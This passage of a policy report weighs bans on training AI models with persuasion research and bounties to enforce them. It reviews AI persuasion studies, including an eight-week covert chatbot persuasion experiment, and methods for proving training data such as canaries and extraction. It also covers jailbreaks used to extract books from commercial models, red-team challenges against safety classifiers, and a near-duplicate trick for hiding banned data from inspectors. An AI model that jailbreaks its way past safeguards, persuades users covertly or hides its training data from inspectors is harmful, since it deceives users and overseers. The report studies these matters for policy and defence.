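Special training also made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Because the second model learned from real people's reactions, a developer could use the same method on a filtered model without using any psychology papers. A ban on listed documents would not cover the conversation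 records unless the regulator listed them too.

### Against professionals, and beyond opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with professional and competitive persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did paid research and competed for bonuses. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

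The number of claims was again closely correlated with persuasion. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, and those conversations were no more effective than the ones based on facts. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

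These results suggest that a model without psychology research would keep most of its ability to change political opinions, because it would still have its factual knowledge and speed. Its ability to get people to act may be affected differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which researchers used models to encourage people to sign real petitions. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

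In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. A mixture of all the strategies, including appeals to anticipated regret, raised it by 23.7 points.

This is the best evidence for the ban, because several of these strategies come from the kind of research it would remove. But the information strategy alone achieved about two-thirds of the full mixture's effect. The models also received their strategy in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use knowledge supplied that way. A campaign that wanted a filtered model to exploit regret could therefore probably include instructions for doing so in the prompt.

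The AI outperformed professional fundraisers as well as debaters. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for the fundraisers. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so in this case concrete information did move people to act.

### Slow, hidden persuasion

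Skladany mainly fears chatbots that shift people's views gradually and without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

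Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered it. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users in this group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

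The hidden and open campaigns both used ordinary models, presumably with the same psychology research in their training data. The effect ranged from negligible to large depending on how much persuading the chatbot got to do. However, the experiment covered only one policy, its instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. It provides little evidence about compulsion loops, shopping or a lonely person's attachment to a companion chatbot, where Skladany's case may be stronger.

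None of these persuasion experiments tested a filtered model, so they don't show how much a datarail would achieve. A direct test looks feasible. Researchers would train two models on the same data, but with psychology research removed for one of them, and give both the same further training for conversation. They would then randomly assign people to talk to one or the other, and measure purchases and petition signatures as well as opinions. The small open model in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by about 6 points with 8 billion weights, not many more than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have. However, its developer had trained it on far more text, so a cheap pair of models might be too weak to persuade anyone. Detecting a gap of a point or two would probably take thousands of participants. It would make sense for lawmakers to fund this test before funding bounties, because if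 the two models proved equally persuasive, the bounties would be enforcing a ban that didn't protect anyone.

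## What a model's answer proves about its training data

Judging a hunter's evidence means comparing the probability that a model would give the same answer if its developer had trained it on a listed work with the probability that it would if the developer had not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is near 1, even an impressive answer is almost useless as evidence.

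### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose 99 in 100 models trained on Kahneman and Tversky's papers can explain loss aversion correctly, and 95 in 100 models trained without the papers can too, because journalists and textbook writers have explained the idea so often. These numbers are invented, but they fit what a filtered model probably still knows. A correct explanation would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and would raise a judge's estimate of the chance of a breach from 50% to 51%.

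A model's summary of a particular study is often weak evidence that it trained on the study itself, because it may have learned the contents elsewhere. Authors who sued OpenAI for training on their books cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) reply in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a model could do this after training only on web pages about the books, such as their Wikipedia entries. Similarly, a model could learn to summarise Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper from textbooks, which have summarised it for decades. A summary of an obscure study would be better evidence, though the model might have learned most of it from the abstract on a publisher's website. The evidence would be stronger if the summary included details that appear only in the full text.

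An answer that gives the 1992 estimate of loss aversion is fairly strong evidence of banned training data only if the ban also covers textbooks. If the ban covers only listed documents, the model could have learned the number from an unlisted textbook.

A long passage that matches a listed work almost word for word is much stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to compose the same hundred words by accident. The main innocent explanation is that the model trained on another text that quoted them. A canary provides even better evidence. It is a random string that a publisher plants in a document to test later whether a model trained on it. Because the string is random, anyone can calculate how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had not trained on the document.

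| Evidence | If the developer trained on the listed work | If the developer did not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct explanation of loss aversion | Almost certain | Almost certain | Close to none |
| A summary of a named study | Likely if the study is well known | Also likely, if textbooks or an abstract cover it | Weak, but better for details found only in the full text |
| A near-verbatim passage of 100 words or more | Uncommon | Very rare, unless other texts quote the passage | Strong, after a search for quotations |
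| A planted canary | Depends on how well the model memorised it | No higher than a probability fixed in advance | Strongest |

Better evidence, such as a canary or a reproduced passage, is harder to get. Any hunter can get a model to explain loss aversion within seconds, but most works contain no canary, and models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

### Why membership inference cannot prove a breach

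Zhang and colleagues treat a training-data proof as a hypothesis test. They imagine a developer who has collected a dataset containing the disputed text, and who tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. To reject that hypothesis, the accuser must show that the model's behaviour would then be very unlikely. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the test accuses the developer anyway:

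FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) falls in S, given that the developer trained f without x ]

Here x is the text, f is the model, T(f, x) is the model's score on the text, and S is the range of scores that the accuser treats as proof. The probability is over the randomness in training, since two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

Membership inference usually scores a text by how well the model predicts it, because models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. To measure the false positive rate, researchers would have to train the model repeatedly without the text and count how often the test still flags it. They can do this with their own small models. Outsiders cannot do it with a commercial model, because they do not know what else was in the dataset or exactly how the developer trained on it, and repeating the training would cost far too much.

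Testers have tried to get around this by looking at texts the model cannot have seen. The simplest choice is text published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer texts cover different events and use different words, so a model may predict an old paper better than a new one without having trained on either. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the difference, but it only works for texts from that short period, which rules out Kahneman and Tversky's papers because they are decades older.

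Authors could instead test a model on both a published work and drafts they had kept private. But publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter". A tester who replaced "loss aversion" with another name Kahneman and Tversky might have chosen would have the same problem, because thousands of later writers used the real one.

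Even well-chosen comparison texts might not reveal the error rate for the disputed text. In an extreme example from the same paper, a model that has never seen the disputed text has a 50% chance of predicting it well because of randomness in training, but always predicts the comparison texts badly. A tester who looked only at the comparison texts would report a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

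Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how an accused developer could exploit this weakness before a judge. The developer collects items that closely resemble the disputed ones but were certainly not in the training data, and shows that the accuser's test flags them too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate for the dataset as a whole. They used image datasets, so the figure may not apply to language models.

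The likely problem for a datarail is a test that seems accurate on a broad sample of web pages but flags any academic paper about loss aversion, whether or not that paper is on the banned list. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these tests are better at recognising a group of similar items than at picking out one of them. This would matter less if the datarail banned a whole subject. If it bans only listed documents, a positive result could justify a closer look at a developer's data, as they recommend, but not a finding of guilt.

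### The canary bound

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: canaries, watermarks and extraction. The canary is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a journal picks a nine-digit number at random from the N = 1 billion possibilities and hides it in the code of an article's web page. A tester later ranks all N numbers by the probability the model assigns to each at that point in the page. The test counts as proof if the hidden number is among the top k.

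Now suppose that the developer never used the page and that nothing else in the training data depended on the number. The model's ranking then has no connection with the journal's random choice. Only k of the N numbers can be in the top k places, so the chance that the journal happened to choose one of them is k/N:

FPR ≤ k/N

With k = 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1,000 divided by 1 billion, or one in a million. The tester does not need to retrain the model or know what else was in its data. The bound holds even if the model favors some numbers over others. If it always ranks 111-111-111 first, for example, that helps the accuser only if the journal happened to pick that number.

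Ranking a billion numbers is a lot of work, so the tester can instead draw 999,999 other numbers at random and check whether the real one ranks above all of them. If the developer is innocent, each of the million numbers is equally likely to rank first, so the chance of a false accusation is again at most one in a million.

The test needs the probability that the model gives to a string chosen by the tester. Anyone can calculate this for a model whose weights are public. Users of commercial chatbots typically cannot see these probabilities, so the developer would have to run the test or let an inspector do it. A hunter with an ordinary account could instead try to get the model to state the canary's number. If the model had never seen the number, 1,000 guesses would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of including it. But this method works only if the model has memorised the canary well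 enough to repeat it.

Publishers can make a model more likely to memorise a canary, a marker string planted in text to help detect whether a model was trained on it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted canaries in the training data of models with up to 2.7 billion weights. The models memorised canaries made of rare tokens more easily than canaries made of random tokens. Repeating a rare-token canary 16 times doubled its measured risk of exposure compared with using it once. A journal could therefore print the same canary in many articles, although a positive result would then show only that the developer had used at least one of those articles.

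Canaries cannot detect training on literature already in circulation, because the publisher has to plant the random string before the developer collects the text. Existing copies of Kahneman and Tversky's papers do not contain one. A journal could add canaries to its website today, but they would be missing from a developer's older copy or a library scan. Developers may also delete canaries along with other hidden page code when they clean their data, whether or not they mean to hide anything.

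*Winter Soldier* (2025) proposes a canary that would be harder to find. Its planted texts teach a model to produce a secret sequence that appears nowhere in the training data, so a developer who searched the data for the sequence would find nothing. The owner can also certify the method's false detection rate. However, a journal using this method would have to publish text designed to change how other people's models behave, and editors and readers might reasonably object.

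Watermarks hide the signal in the choice of words. A program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where a human writer would use about 9, which would happen by chance about seven times in 100 trillion.

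Testers can reportedly detect a watermark's effect on a trained model when as little as 5% of its training text carries the watermark. One publisher's share of a dataset drawn from the whole web is far smaller than that. Scientists are also unlikely to let a program reword their papers to add the watermark, and it cannot be added to copies that other people have already made.

### How long a passage has to be

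Extraction needs nothing planted in advance, so it is the only one of the three methods that works for existing research. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its false positive rate is at most about P/U, where P is the number of prompts a hunter tries and U is the number of equally likely outputs that a model could plausibly have produced without ever seeing the passage.

A prompt of "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so U is tiny and a correct answer proves nothing about the training data. For ordinary prose, U grows quickly with length. If the model had only two plausible choices for each word, there would be 32 possible continuations of five words and about 137 billion of 37 words. A hunter who tried 10,000 prompts would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of getting the right 37 words by luck. Real sentences are less regular, and nobody can count U exactly.

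Research on extraction usually sets a minimum of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured what happens below that minimum. They used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

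With continuations of 10 tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages right. The false positive rate, calculated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was just predictable text. With 50 tokens, the two rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and its text turned out to be in the training data already.

In the same experiment, at 50 tokens, the model reproduced less than 1% of the passages it had certainly trained on. A hunter who fails to extract a listed paper has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

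An inspector with the model's weights could find much more. In a second experiment, Cooper and colleagues used the public weights of Llama 3.1 70B to calculate directly the probability of each 50-token passage in *The Da Vinci Code*. They did the same for a later novel by the same author, which the model could not have seen, excluding any older text it quoted. They counted a passage as memorised if it was more probable than anything left in the later novel. By this standard, the model had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book would be nearly certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

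Zhang and colleagues distrust the kind of comparison this method relies on, because the later novel may differ in ways that affect how well a model predicts it. Cooper and colleagues accept that the strength of a claim depends on how closely the texts match. The disagreement matters for passages that barely pass the threshold, but hardly matters when a model prints several hundred words of a listed paper.

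### Extraction from four commercial models

It was unclear whether hunters could get that far with commercial products until Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried it on four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. In their main experiments, they gave each model only a short opening from a book and asked it to continue.

Near-verbatim recall is a deliberately strict measure. A program finds every stretch of the output that matches the book word for word and in the right order. It joins stretches separated by only a few words, then discards any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. Passages that the model produces out of order may not count, so the measure can miss some extraction.

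The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs are for the main run and leave out the earlier attempts to get each model started.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Jailbreak needed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
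| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue past the first chapter, but 4.0% of the novel is still about 3,200 words. To prove that a developer used a listed work, a hunter needs only one long block of its text.

Two of the four models recited text without a jailbreak, but a developer facing penalties would have a strong reason to add better safeguards. All four models date from early 2025, and their successors may recite text more or less readily.

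Most experiments recovered far less than those with Harry Potter, and recall was usually 10% or lower. The researchers chose 13 books, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. None of the four models reproduced any of the romance *The Duchess War*, although it is in Books3, a widely circulated collection of pirated books. To check for false positives, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the attempt failed at the first step, as expected. That is reassuring, but it is only one book, and the case against coincidence depends mainly on the length of the matches.

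A model would probably reproduce less text from journal articles than from these novels. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their data, and few psychology papers circulate as widely as Harry Potter. Hunters would also have to distinguish memorised text from imitation. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a convincing scene with the right characters and events, but its recall was zero. A model could likewise write a plausible page in Kahneman and Tversky's style that contained none of their text.

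### Passages that survive deletion

A long match shows that the passage was almost certainly somewhere in the training data, but not which document it came from. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by deleting passages from the training data and retraining.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then searched the opening of every training document for 50-token sequences that a model could complete, meaning that it produced the last 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 150,000 such sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

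The researchers looked up a sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the data. The exact filter had missed copies that differed by a single word or by punctuation. Many of the sequences were website boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's standard text with a new surname on each page. Others were famous quotations.

Under the strictest filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a target, the share fell to about 1%. Most of what survived was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model producing the right words without a similar text or an obvious pattern to follow. But the strict filter also removed about 31% of all the training data. Filtering for a shorter list of passages would remove less text, but a developer who tried to remove every trace of the listed works could still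 lose a good deal of harmless text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment, and their model completed 74.4% of its test sequences without having seen any of them word for word. That result and the 40% need not worry a bounty designer much, because the model in Liu and colleagues' main experiment had to produce only 25 new tokens, half the usual minimum. An exact match of several hundred words is much less likely to come from boilerplate.

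Quotations remain a serious problem because reviews and textbooks often quote research. Suppose a developer deletes Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper but keeps 50 textbooks that all quote the same paragraph. The model may well recite that paragraph, which would show memorisation but not a breach. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the easiest passages to extract from a famous paper will often be the most quoted ones. The programme therefore has to search other texts for the same words before it accepts a match. A match is much stronger evidence if it continues well beyond the quoted part or comes from a part of the paper that nobody quotes.

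Cooper and colleagues argue that results like these do not make extraction unreliable. They say that a model trained on a near-duplicate has in effect trained on the passage, and that a comparison with unseen text will reveal any pattern that is merely predictable. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the model memorised the words, but it does not help a judge decide whether the words came from the listed paper or a permitted textbook. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by also banning long quotations, but developers would then be liable for every textbook and lecture handout that contained one.

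Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could deliberately exploit near-duplicates. They took texts that were too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by randomly switching letters between upper and lower case. After further training on these copies, several models could complete the original text, although no long run of its tokens appeared in the data. A developer could teach a model a listed paper this way. An inspector who searched the dataset for the paper's sentences would miss it, but might still catch the developer through extraction.

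A dishonest hunter could also use the trick against an honest developer by posting damaged copies of a listed paper across the web, waiting for the developer to collect them, and then claiming a reward for extracting the paper. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would take patience, but a programme that pays large rewards should plan for it.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

A hunter can also put the banned text into the model's answer without meaning to. The crudest way is to ask the model to repeat a passage in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues did this with 3,000 passages from a model's training data and 3,000 newer ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Someone who had tested only the training passages might have reported extracting 70% of them from the model.

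Nobody would pay a bounty for that, but automated searches can lead to the same error in a less obvious form. An earlier research team proposed that a model has memorised a sentence if a computer can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test, Cooper and colleagues found a qualifying prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, using Llama 2, a model released three years earlier. That prompt contained several of the remark's words.

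A summary in the prompt can also help a model produce matching text. Cooper criticises the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. The researchers gave the models detailed summaries of short excerpts and asked for the full text in the author's style. They generated 100 answers for each excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. They excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the summary, but a model can still assemble a matching phrase from names and events scattered through the summary.

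Cooper points out that in 24 of its 243 results, the paper reported extracting 20–51% of a book even though no answer contained a match longer than 20 words. Even after the researchers trained GPT-4o further on invented stories instead of real novels, their measure gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as almost no extraction. Cooper does not dispute the paper's longest matches, which ran to about 460 words. He helped develop competing measures, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check his objection by running the same prompts on books published after the models' training data ended, a test the paper did not include.

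He wrote the critique because people involved in or planning copyright lawsuits had asked him about citing the paper as evidence. Bounty hunters would have a similar incentive to use whichever measure gave the highest number. A hunter who gives the model a summary of a listed paper, asks for the text in the authors' words and pools the short matches from 100 answers would find some overlap with almost any paper. The programme should therefore require the complete prompts, run the same procedure on a similar paper that the model cannot have seen, and reject the claim if the results look alike.

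### Thousands of attempts

A test that seems accurate for one claim can produce many false accusations when hunters run it thousands of times. Suppose a developer has obeyed the ban and hunters test 10,000 separate claims against its model. A false positive rate of 1% would produce an average of 100 false accusations. A rate of one in a million would produce an average of 0.01, so the chance of even one false accusation would be at most 1%.

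| False positive rate per claim | Expected false accusations in 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.02% | 2 |
| One in a million | 0.01 |

The programme has to base this calculation on the number of attempts, not the number of reports, because hunters will report only the tests that succeed. If they run 10,000 tests with a 1% false positive rate on an innocent developer's model, about 100 will succeed by chance. A regulator who received only those 100 reports might think the case overwhelming.

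A standard of evidence that is acceptable for a single test can therefore be far too loose for a bounty. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a canary test with a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 at a false positive rate of 1%, and recommends the method for forensic use. The ratio comes from simulations, not tests on real models. If one developer in ten broke the rule, a positive result from a single planned test would raise the probability of a breach from 10% to about 89%, enough to justify an investigation. In an open contest with 10,000 attempts, the same test would produce many false positives against every innocent developer.

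The comparison method of Cooper and colleagues has a similar limit. Its guarantee applies to each claim separately, and the lowest false positive rate it can certify depends on the number of comparison texts. With 5,000 texts, the minimum is about 0.02%, which still allows two false accusations in 10,000 claims. To certify a rate of one in a million, a tester would need 999,999 texts that resembled the listed papers but were certainly absent from the training data, and that many may not exist.

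The simplest correction is to decide how much overall risk of a false accusation is acceptable and divide it by the number of attempts. For a total risk of 1% over 10,000 attempts, each test must have a false positive rate of at most one in a million. A nine-digit canary can meet that standard because the tester can choose a k that makes the rate low enough. A long passage that appears in no other text probably meets it too, although nobody can calculate the exact rate.

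Another approach is to test many texts together and limit the expected share of false identifications among those flagged, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. If a developer is innocent, every flag is false, so keeping the expected share below 1% also keeps the chance of any false flag below 1%. The method still depends on a good set of texts that the model was not trained on. It also requires every attempt, including failures, to go into the same calculation, and independent hunters have no reason to report failures unless the programme makes them.

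## Choosing what hunters are asked to find

A bounty's scope sets out which products hunters may test and which findings earn a reward. AI developers already publish such rules, and a training-data bounty could borrow much from them. But the largest developers mostly use bounties to test whether their safeguards hold. A hunter earns the reward by getting a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, regardless of where the model learned the information. Google's 2023 rules were a partial exception because they covered extracting training text, but only if the text was private.

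### Why existing programmes would reject a report about loss aversion

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks other than ordinary security holes (OpenAI, 2026). An older bounty covers those, and OpenAI raised its top payout in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Many of the findings accepted by the safety bounty concern agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. Hunters can also report answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, so in at least one category the violation is the text the model produces.

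OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope. Its examples of what it will not pay for include jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine. That would exclude most published psychology. A hunter would not be paid for getting ChatGPT to explain loss aversion, or even to recite the abstract of the 1979 prospect theory paper.

OpenAI's earlier rules, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, excluded model safety issues more broadly because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The new programme keeps some of that reasoning, since OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete, practical remedies. Retraining a model after a datarail breach would be unlikely to count as such a remedy.

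A draft scale from Anthropic for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks would be even less favourable. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, and a jailbreak that takes them no further rates zero. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

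On a scale of how useful the model's answer is, published psychology would nearly always rate zero, since a manipulator can buy the textbook. A datarail bounty therefore has to rate a finding only by how well it proves that banned material was in the training data.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaking was in scope in only three of 11 mentions. Companies were more willing to accept attacks on data, probably because these attacks can expose private information. Inference attacks, a category that normally includes membership inference, were in scope in four of five mentions, and data leakage was in scope in four of six.

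The companies also gave reasons for rejecting AI reports, and all of them could apply to a datarail report.

| Reason for rejecting a report | Companies giving it | How it could apply to a datarail report |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Reciting a published paper endangers nobody's account or private data |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Chatbots explain loss aversion to anyone who asks |
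| The result is not reproducible | 5 | A model may recite a memorised passage only occasionally |
| The risk is low | 4 | Anyone can read the same research elsewhere |
| The company cannot patch the flaw | 2 | Removing the text's influence means retraining the model |

If a regulator only told developers to add the ban to their existing bounties, developers could reject nearly every report under their usual rules. The law would also have to state that a breach of the ban counts even if it harms no user and has no quick fix.

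### Google's rule on extracting training text

The closest precedent is the set of criteria for AI reports that Google published in 2023 and included in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google accepted attacks that reconstruct training examples word for word if they leak "sensitive, non-public information", but rejected the extraction of public or nonsensitive text.

A behavioural economics paper would fail that test because it is public. Two other exclusions would count against it, since Google sent reports of apparently copyrighted content to a separate channel and did not reward hunters for getting an answer to a harmful question if the answer was already online.

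The rule is still a useful template because it specifies both the evidence required (a word-for-word reconstruction) and the kind of text that counts. A datarail programme could keep the evidence requirement and replace "sensitive, non-public information" with "a work on the public list". It should not copy Google's terminology, because the criteria describe training-data extraction as "also called membership inference", and the two differ greatly as proof.

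Google also had a different purpose. When a model prints someone's private details, the output itself does the harm, so a filter that blocks it solves much of the problem. A datarail is about what goes into the training data, so a filter would only hide the evidence that banned material was there.

Google's reward panel can treat several closely related reports as one, or split a single report into several bugs. A training-data bounty needs a fixed rule for counting findings, because a hunter who has extracted a 30-page paper could otherwise submit each page as a separate finding. The simplest rule is to count all passages from one listed work in one model version as a single finding.

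Google moved AI reports to a new programme in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks because Google does not think a vulnerability programme suits content problems, which users can report through its products instead. SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks includes leaks of sensitive information and theft of model parameters, but does not mention training text. Private training text might qualify as sensitive information, but a published psychology paper almost certainly would not.

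An outside organization can set the scope instead of the developer. Mozilla launched 0DIN in 2024 to pay for reports of flaws in other companies' models, and the security company Gray Swan runs contests in which entrants attack models from several developers. Both have mostly rewarded people for getting past safeguards, but a regulator could run the same kind of program for training data.

### Fixed questions and a fixed target

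OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but runs private ones that pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden questions. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), hunters had to find one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, starting from a clean chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and required hunters to avoid triggering moderation.

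In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It planned to stop testing GPT-5.5 on 27 July and leave only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI promised to tell hunters about later changes, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether the programme now covers a newer model.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also pays only for universal jailbreaks. Accepted hunters receive free access to a test version of the company's most advanced model with its current safeguards, and a set of harmful biological questions that they must keep secret. Anthropic grades the model's answers with an internal rubric and pays more for detailed, accurate ones.

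A fixed set of questions lets a developer measure how much effort its safeguards withstand. In the first test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), hunters had two months to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added input and output filters answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. The filters also blocked too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic revised them.

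In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get an improved version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Testers then spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on a newer system that Anthropic described in 2026. They found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak.

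When skilled hunters try for a long time to break a safeguard and fail, that is good evidence that it is strong, at least against people with similar skills. Failing to find banned training text after a long search is much weaker evidence of compliance, because models can recite only a small part of their training data. The programme's rules should therefore forbid developers from advertising an unclaimed bounty as proof that they obeyed the ban.

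Whether a jailbreak is universal also matters less under a datarail. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer one biological question may be a minor flaw, whereas one that works on all such questions gives an attacker a working tool. A single passage from a listed work is enough to show a breach of a datarail. A universal jailbreak would help a hunter search for that passage but would not itself show a breach.

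Anthropic left its filters unchanged throughout the public challenge so that participants could look for weaknesses in one particular system. A datarail programme should also keep filters unchanged during each round. Otherwise, a developer who noticed hunters extracting a listed paper could add a filter to stop the model from reciting it.

The programme should also keep older models in scope for longer than safeguard bounties do. Releasing a new model doesn't remove what an older one learned from banned material, so hunters should be able to test every version still on sale. When one of Anthropic's safeguard bounty rounds ended in May 2025, participants moved on to Claude Opus 4, as *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains. That makes sense for a company that wants to improve its next safeguards.

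### Fixed passages or an open search

A training-data bounty could give hunters a fixed set of passages, much as Anthropic gives them a fixed set of questions. The organisers could choose passages that nobody else quotes and pair each one with text from a similar paper published too late for the model to have seen. Fixing the number of passages would also make the risk of a false accusation easier to calculate.

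However, five or ten passages would be far too few. Even if the developer had trained on all ten, a model that could recite 0.74% of such passages, the rate Cooper and colleagues found for OLMo 2 at 50 tokens, would have only a 7% chance of being able to recite any of them. The chance would be about 52% with 100 passages and 95% with 400. These figures assume that the passages are independent, which passages from the same paper are not, and a larger model would probably have memorised more. Still, a fixed set would probably need hundreds of passages.

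A set with that many passages would be hard to keep secret. If it leaked, a developer could train the model to refuse or garble those passages and do nothing about the rest of the banned material.

In an open search, hunters can look for any passage from any work on the list. They can cover far more text and use their judgement about which papers a model is likely to have memorised. They will also find more chance matches and famous quotations, but requiring a long minimum length and searching other texts for the same passage should catch most of these. An open search is the better choice for hunters, while the programme's staff could keep a secret set of several hundred passages for their own tests.

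### Which version of the model to test

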